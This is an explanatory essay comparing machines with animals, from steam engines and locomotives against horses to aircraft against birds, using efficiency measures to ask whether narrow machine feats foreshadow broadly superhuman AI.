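# Why machines beat animals at single feats long before they had general competence, and what that says about the timing of superhuman AI

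## What it means for a machine to surpass an animal

Engineers have compared machines with animals for about as long as they have built machines to do animals' work, and the unit horsepower comes from that practice. On most tasks with a single clear measure, such as speed, load or distance, some machine now outperforms every animal. But machines could haul and calculate better than any living thing when none of them could do what a rat or a small child does in an ordinary day, which is to move about an unfamiliar place, handle whatever turns up there and recover when something goes wrong. Artificial intelligence (AI) seems to have followed a similar order. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no program could hold a sensible conversation. Forecasters therefore ask whether the record of machines and animals can help predict when AI will become broadly superhuman, meaning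 better than the best people at nearly every kind of task.

A machine can hold a record and still be useless outside the conditions in which it set that record. In August 2026 a humanoid robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. But according to CBS News' *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100-meter sprint world record* (2026), the robots in the race could stop only by slamming into a cushion, and were carried off on stretchers.

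An older and slower robot, Ranger, makes a better test case because its builders published the details. On 1 and 2 May 2011, it walked 65 kilometres on one battery charge, without stopping and without anyone touching it. *Design and control of Ranger* (Bhounsule, Cortell and Ruina, 2012) describes a 9.9-kilogram machine with no knees and four legs that swing in two pairs. It only walked steadily on level ground, and a person had to start it by hand and steer it with a model-aeroplane radio control. A small rock could have made it fall, according to *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024). Few people could walk 65 kilometres without a pause, but most can steer themselves and step over a small rock, so whether Ranger surpassed people at walking depends on which of these abilities one measures.

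### Three ways of surpassing an animal

The simplest way to compare a machine with an animal is by absolute results, such as which goes faster, lifts more or travels further, regardless of the resources it uses. One measurement settles the comparison, which is why most famous dates in the history of machines mark results of this kind.

An efficiency comparison divides the result by the energy used or by the mass of the machine or animal that produced it. A machine can be far ahead of an animal in absolute results but far behind in efficiency, and engineers may match the animal's efficiency only decades after they match its absolute results.

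The most demanding comparison requires a machine to do the whole job under the animal's own constraints. Burden and colleagues list some that robot builders can ignore: an animal must grow from a single cell, repair its own body and carry everything it needs to reproduce. It must also find its own fuel. Applied strictly, this standard means no machine has ever surpassed any animal at anything, so it can't be used to date when machines pulled ahead. A usable version keeps only the constraints that affect the work, so the machine must operate on unmodified ground, carry its energy or find it on the way, and manage without help.

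Even the usable version is hard to measure. Burden and colleagues judge runners by range (how far they go unaided), agility (how well they reach and cross the surfaces around them) and robustness (how well they keep the other two when the body or the ground changes). Range can be measured as a distance, but robustness has no agreed unit. A horse can run throughout its growth from foal to adult, while its mass increases 20-fold, and many lizards and insects keep going after shedding a limb to distract a predator. A robot's performance drops steeply with a heavy load or a damaged leg. In an informal companion piece, *Why can animals outrun robots?* (2024), Burden recalls that the original plan was a datasheet of numbers for many animals and robots. It failed partly because the existing metrics did not capture differences that seemed obvious to anyone watching.

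The three kinds of comparison come apart in practice as well as in principle. When Burden and colleagues compared running robots with animals part by part, the engineered parts matched or beat the biological ones with few exceptions. Carbon fibre was three to five times as stiff for its density as bone or metal. Batteries were a notable exception, since they store about 50 times less useful energy per kilogram than animal fat. Yet in 2024 the animals still came out ahead on range, agility and robustness alike, and the review puts this down to how well an animal's parts work together. For four-legged robots the pattern held into 2026: *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) reports that robot actuators already exceed muscle in power density and peak torque, while the robots remain well short of animals in top speed. (Bolt's record is a soft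 target by this standard, since people are slow runners for mammals of their size.)

### The measures

Cost of transport is the energy that a mover uses, divided by its weight times the distance it covers:

$$\text{cost of transport} = \frac{E}{m g d} = \frac{P}{m g v}$$

Here $E$ is energy in joules, $m$ is mass in kilograms, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared) and $d$ is distance in metres. The second form, with power $P$ in watts and speed $v$ in metres per second, gives the same answer for steady movement. The units cancel, so we can compare a beetle with a lorry, and a lower number means more efficient movement. On its long walk, Ranger used 493 watt-hours, or about 1.77 million joules, to move its weight of 97 newtons over 65,000 metres, which gives 0.28.

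The formula doesn't specify which energy to count. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) distinguished an energetic cost, which counts all the energy the machine consumes, from a mechanical cost, which counts only the useful work at the joints. Their 13-kilogram Cornell biped, a forerunner of Ranger, used 11 watts to walk at 0.4 metres per second. About 3 of those watts became mechanical work, so its energetic cost was about 0.2 and its mechanical cost about 0.055. Their figures for human walking were almost the same, 0.2 and 0.05. They estimated an energetic cost of 3.2 for Asimo, Honda's humanoid of the period, which is about 16 times the human figure.

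Estimates of the cost of transport for human walking vary. Burden and colleagues give Ranger's as half the human figure. Bhounsule and colleagues got the robot down to 0.19 in a separate trial after the long walk, which would put a person near 0.4, twice the value that Collins and colleagues used. Other common estimates are around 0.34. Much of the spread probably comes from whether the estimate includes the energy that a resting body uses anyway. Ranger's cost of transport was 0.28 on the day of its distance record, so it was more efficient than a person by some of these estimates and less efficient by others. Differences of less than a factor of two in this measure deserve little trust unless both figures count energy the same way.

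Specific power is the power delivered per kilogram of engine, motor or muscle:

$$\text{specific power} = \frac{P}{m_{\text{engine}}}$$

A figure for a single component, such as a motor or a muscle, sets a limit on what the whole body might do but does not show what the body achieves. It also matters whether the component can sustain that figure or only reach it briefly. Heat and energy supply keep both motors and muscles from sustaining their peaks, and the energy that muscle keeps ready for immediate use lasts only a few seconds.

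Senses are usually compared by threshold sensitivity, the weakest signal that an animal or instrument can reliably tell from no signal, such as the faintest light or the lowest concentration of a vapour in air. A lower threshold is better, but it means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that always reports a smell never misses one. A low threshold also does not show that the detector can tell one smell from another.

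Many of these comparisons span such wide ranges that people express them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of a hundred. Asimo's energy use, for example, was a little over one order of magnitude worse than a person's.

### A worked example

We can compare a 70-kilogram person who walks at 1 metre per second and uses 210 watts with an invented 100-kilogram legged courier robot that runs at 5 metres per second and uses 5,000 watts. The robot's battery holds 10 million joules. We also assume that the person's 20 kilograms of leg muscle can deliver 1,000 watts in a short burst, and that the robot's 20 kilograms of motors can deliver 10,000. With gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared, the person weighs 700 newtons and the robot 1,000.

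| Measure | Person | Robot | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 m/s | 5 m/s | Robot, 5 times |
| Cost of transport | 210 / (700 × 1) = 0.3 | 5,000 / (1,000 × 5) = 1.0 | Person, about 3 times |
| Peak specific power | 1,000 / 20 = 50 W/kg | 10,000 / 20 = 500 W/kg | Robot, 10 times |
| Carry a small parcel 30 km over a hill path, alone | Arrives in a little over 8 hours | Battery empty after 10 km, even on the flat | Person |

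On a 10-kilometre track, the robot finishes in 33 minutes and the person in 2 hours 47 minutes, so a newspaper could fairly report that a machine had beaten a human courier. On the hill path, however, the robot does not finish. Which of them is more efficient also depends on the measure, since the robot's motors are much stronger for their mass than the person's muscles, but it wastes more of the energy it carries.

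The size of the energy gap depends on the denominator. Cost of transport divides energy per metre by the mover's whole weight, which makes a heavy machine look more efficient. Someone who pays for the delivery cares about energy per parcel, and the robot uses 1,000 joules a metre to the person's 210, nearly five times as much. A different robot could reverse the first two rows. One that moved at half a metre per second with a cost of transport of 0.15 would lose on speed and win on energy, and Ranger was roughly that type of machine.

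### Three senses of general competence

Doing a whole job is still doing one job. The claim that machines lack general ability is about something wider, and it is easy to get wrong because of a habit that the roboticist Rodney Brooks has described. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, pointed out that people who see a machine perform a task credit it with the competence that a person who did the same task would have. A person who plays chess at master level can also explain a move and teach a beginner. The chess programs of the time outplayed every human and could do neither. In people such skills come together, so the inference is usually safe, and with machines it is not. (Brooks was also confident about the limits of AI in general, and later systems have overtaken much of what he wrote on that.)

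"General competence" can mean at least three separate things.

Breadth is the number of different tasks that a system does well. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) calls this "generality". As quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), the framework defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level, and performance as the depth of its ability on a given task. The levels run from the median skilled adult ("Competent") through the 90th and 99th percentiles ("Expert" and "Virtuoso") to better than everyone ("Superhuman"). Breadth is hard to test in full. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

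Machines and animals can also be compared by their ability to take on new tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of experience. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can make a system highly skilled at any chosen task. Intelligence therefore has to be tested on tasks that nobody prepared the system for.

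The last sense of surpassing an animal is operating without help in ordinary surroundings. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks argues that most successful AI products have a person somewhere in the loop who makes up for their failures. His examples include owners who lift stuck robot vacuum cleaners and remote staff who were helping driverless cars in San Francisco every couple of minutes when he wrote. He contrasts chess, where no unexpected piece appears on the board, with roads, where rare events keep occurring. "Levels of AGI" also grades autonomy separately from performance and generality, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains.

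A system can have breadth, the ability to learn or the ability to work alone without having the others. A thousand specialist programs on one computer would have breadth but could not learn a new task. Collins and colleagues described a robot, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that taught itself to walk in about ten minutes, or 600 steps. It kept adapting as it crossed bricks, wooden tiles and carpet, but it could learn only to walk. A robot vacuum cleaner works alone in a real home for most of the day but has neither breadth nor much ability to learn.

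General competence here means doing many different tasks, including new ones, in ordinary surroundings, without anyone rebuilding or retraining the machine for each. A rat meets this standard. Tests of AI models mostly measure breadth, and some measure performance on new tasks, so a high score is evidence for part of general competence. A narrow feat is one task with a fixed measure of success, such as top speed or a chess rating.

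### The claim and the forecasting question

The claim to test is that machines excel at single tasks long before they become generally capable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a version of this claim about AI as of April 2025 in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They class AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", and note that no system had yet reached even the "Competent" level across most tasks.

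Part of the claim is true by definition. If general competence requires a certain standard on many tasks, machines must reach that standard on the first task no later than on the last. The historical record can show how long the gap between the two was, and whether the machines that set the narrow records were steps towards the general ones or dead ends. A general machine could also have overtaken specialized machines at their own tasks, and a single clear case of that would weaken the claim considerably.

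General competence is also harder to date than a narrow record. A record is a measured result on a specific day, but the date of general competence depends on the threshold chosen, and raising that threshold from the median adult to the 99th percentile could shift the date by years.

The delay between machines beating animals at a single feat and reaching general competence matters most to forecasters. If that delay has usually been long and stays long, another superhuman score at a single task is weak evidence that broadly superhuman AI is near. The same score is stronger evidence if the delay has been shrinking, or if narrow records tend to cluster shortly before general competence arrives.

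AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set out to collect evidence of this kind in AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019). The reasoning is that engineers and evolution have worked on many of the same design problems, that intelligence is one more such problem, and that regularities in the others might carry over. The project page lists 32 candidates, among them flying, jumping, pumping blood, detecting light, adhesion and storing energy. For each, the group planned to find the best evolved and engineered solutions and ask:

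- how long engineers took to go from half of evolution's best performance to matching it, and then to doubling it;
- what the curve of progress looked like around the crossing point;
- how efficient the first machine to match evolution was, per unit of energy or mass;
- how much longer engineers needed to match evolution on efficiency as well;
- how closely the first successful machine resembled the evolved design.

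The more similar the answers were across problems, the more strongly AI Impacts would expect AI to fit the same pattern. Its 2019 page had no results yet, but the group later published figures for particular machines, including the energy efficiency of the Wright brothers' aircraft.

In this design, as in any such comparison, a machine that beats an animal may not have beaten the best that evolution could produce, because natural selection favors speed or lifting power only as far as it helps the animal survive and reproduce. The five questions separate absolute performance from efficiency, which most popular accounts fail to do, but they cover one problem at a time, so they can't be used to measure the wait between a narrow feat and general competence. Measuring that wait requires looking at whole jobs and at how long animals or people kept doing them after a machine had beaten them.

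## Hauling and land travel: engines and wheels against muscle, 1712 to the 1970s

Horses are a good test of how long an animal stays in work after a machine has beaten it, because people counted horses and recorded what they could pull. Steam engines first competed with them at pumping water out of mines. In 1702 Thomas Savery, an English engineer who was selling a steam pump, argued that an engine as strong as two horses could do the work of ten or twelve, because a mine had to keep that many to have two working at any moment (quoted in Ptak, 2011, *The Incredible and Useless Dog Engines of 1895 and 1939 Continued*).

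Savery's pump was rather ineffective, and Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, near Dudley Castle in the English Midlands. Until then, as Russell notes in *In Pursuit Of Power*, people had relied on wind, water and muscle. According to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine*, the machine made 12 strokes a minute, each lifting 10 gallons of water from a depth of 153 feet. Ten imperial gallons weigh 100 pounds, so the engine did 183,600 foot-pounds of work a minute, or about 5.6 horsepower. A few horses could match that for a shift, but EBSCO's *Steam Engine is Developed* gives the engine's practical advantage as a coal fire that could burn day and night. By Savery's ratio of five or six horses kept for each one at work, the engine replaced about 30 horses.

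Newcomen's engine also wasted nearly all its fuel. In 1774 the engineer John Smeaton compared an old pumping engine at Long Benton colliery, near Newcastle, with the improved one he had designed to replace it. The old engine did 4.6 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal and the new one 9.1 million, according to *Long Benton Colliery* in Grace's Guide. A bushel of coal holds roughly a billion joules, so even the better engine turned only about 1 per cent of the energy into work. Working muscle converts 20 to 25 per cent. Sixty-two years after Newcomen's engine, steam was well ahead of the horse in absolute results but less than a tenth as efficient. Colliery owners could accept the waste because they had plenty of coal, which could not be used as horse feed.

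James Watt, who later improved on Newcomen's design, introduced the term horsepower to advertise his engines. One horsepower is about 746 watts, enough to lift 550 pounds one foot every second, as PetMD's *How Much Horsepower Does a Horse Have?* (2022) explains. A healthy draught horse averages roughly that over a full day, according to BBC Science Focus' *How much horsepower does a horse have?*, but its peak is much higher. The same article reports a 1993 estimate by biologists R. D. Stevenson and R. J. Wassersug, who multiplied a cautious 100 watts per kilogram by the mass of a horse's muscle and got 18,000 watts, or 24 horsepower. If they were right, one horse could briefly deliver four times the power of the Dudley engine.

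### The Rainhill trials

Unlike a pumping engine, which stayed in one place, a locomotive had to move its own weight, fuel and water and still have power left for a load. In October 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held a contest at Rainhill, near Liverpool, to see whether any locomotive could do this well enough to pull its trains. The first version of the rules, which Physick (2011) describes in *Rainhill Trials*, required a six-ton engine to pull 20 tons at 10 miles an hour, "day by day, on a well-constructed Railway". The organisers later set the load at three times each engine's weight. The course was a mile and three-quarters long, and according to Linda Hall Library's *Rainhill Trials*, each engine had to make ten round trips and then repeat them. That makes 70 miles, about the distance from Liverpool to Manchester and back.

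One of the five entrants, Cycloped, was powered by a horse walking on a treadmill. It reached 5 miles an hour before the horse fell through the floor, according to Spartacus Educational's *Rainhill Trials*. Robert Stephenson's Rocket was the only entrant to finish the course. Accounts of its speed differ. Science Museum Group's *Stephenson's Rocket* gives an average of 12 miles an hour (19 kilometres an hour) and a top speed of 30 (48), while IET's *How a father and son kept the industrial revolution on the rails* puts its load at 13 tons and says that it reached 30 miles an hour only without carriages.

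Rocket was no faster than a horse, but it could keep up its pace while pulling 13 tons, which no horse could do. Some horses gallop at nearly 70 kilometres an hour, and *The Mechanics of Horse Legs* (Hildebrand, 1987) mentions one that covered 80 kilometres at an average of 18.2 kilometres an hour, close to Rocket's pace over the trial.

Rocket did this in a structured environment, one arranged to suit the machine. Before any locomotive ran from Liverpool to Manchester, surveyors had chosen a gentle route and labourers had cut through high ground, bridged low ground and built a firm bed across a peat bog. The rails steered the locomotive, a crew fed the fire, filled the boiler and watched the line ahead, and a workshop repaired whatever broke. The locomotive only had to turn its wheels hard enough. A carthorse needs a driver too, but it places its own feet, walks round holes, climbs banks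 and recovers from minor injuries with rest.

### Why wheels need hard ground

A rolling wheel loses energy mainly because the wheel and the ground deform under the load. The ground then pushes back at a point slightly ahead of the axle, and this offset acts as a brake. For a wheel of radius $R$ that carries a load $W$, with an offset $a$, the pull that keeps it rolling is

$$F = W\,\frac{a}{R}$$

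Energy is pull times distance, so $a/R$ is also the wheel's mechanical cost of transport. On a hard surface with an offset of 1 millimetre, a wheel with a radius of 500 millimetres needs a pull of 1/500 of its load. On soft ground the offset might be 50 millimetres, which raises the pull to a tenth of the load.

Even on perfect ground, walking uses energy in ways that rolling on wheels does not. Wilson (1973), in *Bicycle Technology*, notes that a muscle uses energy whenever it is tense, even if nothing moves, so just standing takes energy. A walker also lifts and lowers the whole body at every step, speeds up and slows down each leg, and loses energy each time a foot strikes the ground. A cyclist sits, so the leg muscles don't have to hold the body up. The downward push of one leg raises the other, and the bicycle can coast.

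Very few animals roll, and the usual explanation is the terrain. *Wind-Powered Wheel Locomotion, Initiated by Leaping Somersaults*, a study of beetle larvae that roll along beaches in the wind, notes that wheels lose most of their efficiency on anything but smooth, hard surfaces, clear only low obstacles and turn badly. A wheel on an axle would also be hard to grow, because blood vessels and nerves can't cross a joint that turns without limit. The biologist Michael LaBarbera thought the terrain mattered a great deal. "Whenever rotating systems are a feasible mode of transportation," he wrote, organisms have evolved to use them. Science Musings (1993), which quotes him, describes a small crustacean on the beaches of Panama that can't walk out of water and travels by backward somersaults, rolling for nearly half of each one. But an animal that rolls its whole body needs no axle, so such cases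 can't show whether the terrain or the difficulty of growing an axle matters more.

The historian Richard Bulliet found that wheels disappeared from the Middle East between about 200 and 500 AD and, in most areas, did not return until after 1800. In Columbia News' *Professor's Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*, he attributes this to cost, because camels were stronger than oxen and fed themselves on desert plants.

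### The energy cost of moving

In *What Price Speed* (1950), Giuseppe Gabrielli, the director of engineering at Fiat, and the aerodynamicist Theodore von Karman compared vehicles of every kind on one diagram. They divided each vehicle's maximum power by its weight times its top speed. This is the cost-of-transport formula with engine output in place of fuel, so their values are closer to a mechanical cost than an energetic one. They added people and horses "for curiosity's sake". The table's values for people and horses are calculated from the weights, speeds and powers they listed.

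| Mover | Speed | Power / (weight × speed) |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 5 km/h | 0.07 |
| Cyclist on a pleasure trip | 25 km/h | 0.03 |
| Horse and carriage, trotting | 14 km/h | 0.013 |
| Racehorse and jockey, galloping | 62 km/h | 0.02 |
| Truck | 97 km/h | 0.04 |
| Airliner | 320 to 480 km/h | 0.08 |
| American freight train | 97 km/h | 0.0025 |

Passenger cars fell on almost the same curve as trucks. The rows for animals are the least reliable. Gabrielli and von Karman called those data "somewhat arbitrary", and the 2 horsepower they assigned to a galloping racehorse looks low beside an estimated peak of 24.

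The gap between the truck and the train is more trustworthy, and it shows how much of a locomotive's success is due to the track. A horse working at one horsepower and walking at 4 kilometres an hour pulls with a force of about 670 newtons. That force would keep 1.7 tonnes moving at the truck's value of 0.04, and 27 tonnes at the train's value. These tonnages are only illustrative, because both values come from vehicles of 1950 at high speed, but rails multiply what any puller can move, including a horse. The engine made it possible to pull such loads fast and for hours.

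The machine's advantage disappeared off the road. According to an editor's note to the 1950 paper, cross-country vehicles would have a higher specific resistance than a pedestrian, meaning they needed more power for their weight and speed, and would be about level with a helicopter. Bicycles seem to do better. *Collision-based energetic comparison of rolling and hopping over obstacles* (Giardina and Iida, 2018) cites a study in which cyclists and runners used similar amounts of energy on an off-road track, and the cyclists finished well ahead.

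Physiologists count the energy in food or fuel instead. Wilson estimated that a walker uses about 0.75 calories per gram of body weight per kilometre and a cyclist 0.15, which convert to costs of transport of about 0.32 and 0.06. He relied on data for animals and machines from Vance Tucker of Duke University, who published his own comparison in 1975. According to Mirkin's *Bicycles Are Most Energy-Efficient*, Tucker ranked the cyclist, who powers a machine with muscle, as the most efficient, followed by the condor, salmon, horse, jet, walker, runner and car.

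How a car compares with a walker depends on what counts as its load. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that motor vehicles take about 30 joules per kilogram per metre if only the passengers' mass counts, a cost of transport of about 3, ten times the walker's. But passenger vehicles account for roughly 15 times as much moving mass as the people in them, so if the vehicle's own weight counts as well, the cost of transport falls to about 0.2, slightly better than walking. Freight trains use little energy even when only the cargo counts. A post in the forum thread *Human on a bicycle is the most efficient traveler* converts the fuel figures of the American railway CSX into 0.042 calories per gram per kilometre, less than a third of the cyclist's figure.

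### How long horses stayed at work

The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, 72 years after Rainhill. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove the factories, but horses still ploughed, pulled carts and canal boats, worked underground and carried armies. For the United States, Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* gives 8.27 million horses, ponies and mules in 1870, 21.5 million in 1900 and more than 25 million at the 1920 peak. These figures show that half a century of railway building left most of the horses' work in place, though they don't prove that railways created work for horses, because the country was expanding throughout.

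The decline in draft animals took much less time than the wait for it to begin. American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, when they had about 4.1 million horses and mules, according to the census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026). Unlike a locomotive, a tractor could work on soft, unprepared soil, and unlike a horse, it didn't need feeding when idle. Horses and tractors nonetheless shared farms for decades. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, analyse this as a problem of when to replace capital, and conclude that the shift to tractors was far more rapid than historians had generally thought.

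Trucks competed with the railways somewhat as horses had. Gabrielli and von Karman noted that freight was already moving from rail to road, even though a truck needed 16 times as much pull per ton as a train. They attributed the shift mainly to the truck's flexibility and lower handling costs. Shippers were willing to use much more energy for a vehicle that could go to more places.

### Whether the road counts as part of the machine

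A locomotive should arguably be judged together with its rails. The Liverpool and Manchester company bought a transport system, and the track was as much a product of engineering as the boiler. Horses depended on a system too. Farm draught animals in the United States ate the output of about 22 per cent of all harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920, and those in cities and mines another 5 per cent, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*. At the peak in 1915 this took 93 million acres, an area larger than Germany. Carts also needed roads, and in Britain cyclists campaigned successfully for better ones before there were any motorists.

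The objection is right for questions about transport. To find the cheapest way to move cotton from Liverpool to Manchester, one should compare the total cost of track, engines, coal and crews with that of horses, fodder and roads. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the total movement of human bodies, measured as mass times distance, has grown 40-fold since 1850, and they attribute the growth to infrastructure as well as to vehicles and a larger population.

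To judge a locomotive's competence, we have to count the track separately, because people must build it again for every new route. A horse that has ploughed one field can plough the next without such preparation. Rails were therefore profitable where traffic was heavy, and horses kept the scattered, irregular jobs that made up most of the work.

Even the tractor, which took over those jobs about two centuries after Newcomen's engine, had very little general competence. Unlike a horse, it couldn't find its way home or stop at the edge of a ditch without a farmer in the seat. A machine can therefore displace an animal or a worker long before it can do everything they did.

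## Flight, 1783 to today

Unlike a locomotive, an aircraft needs no track between landing places, but it has to hold itself up. A balloon stays up without power because it weighs less than the air it displaces. On 21 November 1783 one of the Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloons carried two men over Paris for about 25 minutes, a load that no bird could have lifted. But a balloon drifts with the wind, and a gas bag large enough to lift an engine has a lot of drag. In 1852 the French engineer Henri Giffard hung a 3-horsepower steam engine under a gas bag and flew 27 kilometres from Paris. He could steer, but he couldn't fly back against the wind.

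### Lift, drag and the failure of flapping wings

Many inventors who wanted to fly without gas copied birds, whose wings hold them up and push them forward in the same stroke. Their machines failed, and by 1680 the Italian physiologist Giovanni Borelli had a good explanation: human muscles are too weak for the body's weight.

The air's force on a wing has two parts: lift, which acts at right angles to the direction of travel, and drag, which acts backwards. In steady level flight lift equals weight and thrust equals drag. Power is force times speed, so flying takes

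$$P = D v = \frac{m g v}{L/D}$$

where $D$ is drag and $L/D$ is the ratio of lift to drag. The same ratio gives the distance that an aircraft glides for each metre of height it loses. A fit person can sustain about 250 watts. If the person and the wings together have a mass of 100 kilograms, flying at 5 metres per second requires a lift-to-drag ratio of about 20. Nobody could build a wing that good and that light before plastic film and carbon fibre. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel, and even that machine had fixed wings and a propeller. The first flapping machine to hold its height on human power flew in Canada in 2010, for 19 seconds after a tow.

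Flapping works well at small sizes. The French inventor Alphonse Pénaud flew a rubber-powered flapping model in the 1870s. But larger flyers have to fly faster to support their weight, so they need more power per kilogram, and those that flap also have to stop and reverse their heavy wings twice in every beat.

George Cayley, an English baronet, separated the two jobs of a bird's wing, lift and thrust. In 1799 he engraved a silver disc with a design for a machine that had a fixed wing for lift, paddles for thrust and a tail for steering. This let inventors work on each part separately. They could test a wing as a glider, without an engine, and an engine only had to turn a shaft. In 1853 one of Cayley's gliders carried a man across a Yorkshire valley, but Cayley still had no engine light enough to keep such a machine in the air.

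### Engine power and control

The power formula shows how light the engine had to be. If the engine makes up a fraction $f$ of the aircraft's mass and the propeller turns a fraction $\eta$ of the engine's power into thrust, the engine's specific power must be at least

$$\frac{P_{\text{engine}}}{m_{\text{engine}}} = \frac{g v}{\eta f (L/D)}$$

Fernandez (2020) puts the mass of the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer at 274 to 338 kilograms. According to The Autopian, its engine weighed about 190 pounds (86 kilograms) and gave 16 horsepower at start-up but only 12 once warm. If we assume the higher mass, an airspeed of 13.5 metres per second, a propeller efficiency of 75 per cent and a lift-to-drag ratio of 6 or 7, the Flyer needed about 100 to 115 watts per kilogram of engine. The engine delivered 104 when warm, while Giffard's steam engine and boiler had produced about 14. The Flyer would not have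 flown with an engine that weighed twice as much for the same power.

The petrol engine was also efficient from the start. AI Impacts (2020) calculates from Orville Wright's fuel figures that about 23 per cent of the fuel's energy reached the shaft. That is about as efficient as muscle and far more efficient than the early colliery engines.

So engines set the earliest possible date for powered flight, a point the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has used in an argument about AI. But they don't fully explain why it came in 1903, since others had enough power and still failed. In 1890 the French engineer Clément Ader's steam-powered machine flew about 50 metres, some 20 centimetres off the ground, with no effective control. Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had a petrol engine that produced roughly four times as much power per kilogram as the Wrights' engine, but his aircraft fell into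 the Potomac on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew.

The Wrights had spent most of their effort on control. Otto Lilienthal, the leading glider pilot of the 1890s, steered by swinging his body, and he died after a crash in 1896. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds regain their balance by twisting their wing tips. In the brothers' design, the pilot lay in a cradle and shifted his hips to pull wires that twisted the wings. One side gained lift and the other lost it, so the machine rolled. The side with more lift also had more drag, which swung the nose the wrong way, so the brothers linked a movable rudder to the same wires. An elevator at the front controlled pitch. They tested wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and practised on gliders for three seasons before they fitted an engine.

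On 17 December 1903 the Flyer made four flights, the first of 12 seconds and the last of 59 seconds and 260 metres. Then a gust rolled the parked machine over and wrecked it.

### When aeroplanes passed birds

Aeroplanes took more than four decades to pass birds on the obvious measures. Biologists established several of the bird records much later, so the dates compare old aircraft with what we now know about birds.

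| Measure | Best bird | When an aeroplane passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Load | A few kilograms | 1903, when the Wright Flyer carried a person |
| Speed in level flight | Common swift, about 112 km/h | 1911 |
| Speed in a dive | Peregrine falcon, over 320 km/h | Early 1920s, in level flight |
| Height | Rüppell's vulture, about 11,300 m | Late 1920s |
| Non-stop distance | Bar-tailed godwit, 13,560 km | 1946, with a flight of 18,083 km |
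| Time aloft | Common swift, about 10 months | Not by 2025, when the record reached 67 days |

According to EarthSky's *Longest nonstop bird flight*, a five-month-old godwit left Alaska on 13 October 2022 and landed in Tasmania 11 days later. A US Navy Lockheed Neptune had already flown further, from Perth, Australia, to Columbus, Ohio, in 55 hours.

Birds and aeroplanes had similar ranges for so long because they face the same limits. UBC's *Air Transport* gives the physicist David MacKay's formula for range, which divides the energy in a kilogram of fuel by $g$, then multiplies the result by the lift-to-drag ratio, the share of take-off weight that is fuel and the efficiency of the engine. For a Boeing 747 this comes to 4,600 km × 17 × 175/400 × 1/3, or about 11,400 kilometres. A godwit's fat holds nearly as much energy per kilogram as kerosene and makes up about half of the bird's weight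 at take-off.

The 67-day flight belongs to the Zephyr, an unmanned solar-powered aeroplane that flies at about 70,000 feet, above the weather. It took off from Kenya in February 2025, according to LADbible (2025). (A balloon has done better. Loon, a company owned by Google's parent, kept one up for 312 days.)

### The AI Impacts comparison of efficiency

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines on two measures. The first is mass times distance per unit of energy, in kilogram-metres per joule. A score of 1 on this measure corresponds to a cost of transport of about 0.1. The second is distance per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule, which doesn't account for the flyer's weight.

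The estimates are simple enough to check:

- For the albatross, Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, took an average ground speed of 12 metres per second and a metabolic rate in flight of 2.35 times the resting rate, or about 50 watts. That gives 240 metres per kilojoule. Multiplying by adult masses of 5.9 to 12.7 kilograms gives 1.4 to 3.0 kg·m/J.
- For the jumbo jet, Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400*, took 10.77 kilograms of fuel per kilometre at 44 megajoules per kilogram. The mass ranged from 183,523 kilograms empty to 396,893 at maximum take-off weight, which gives 0.39 to 0.83 kg·m/J.
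- For the Wright Flyer, the engine's power and fuel use and the mass of 274 to 338 kilograms give 0.022 to 0.061 kg·m/J.

The Flyer's score of 0.04 is probably too low. Its distance per unit of energy implies a speed of about 4.5 metres per second, its ground speed into a strong headwind on the longest flight. Its airspeed was about three times as high, so its score in still air would have been around 0.13.

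| Flyer | Mass × distance / energy (kg·m/J) | Distance / energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 350,000 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.13 |
| Wright Model B | 0.036–0.12 | 0.16 |
| Vickers Vimy | 0.081–0.25 | 0.038 |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.25–0.50 | 0.083 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.0078 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
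| Paramotor (powered paraglider) | 0.058–0.10 | 0.36 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.19–0.46 | 3.3 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (added in 2022) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

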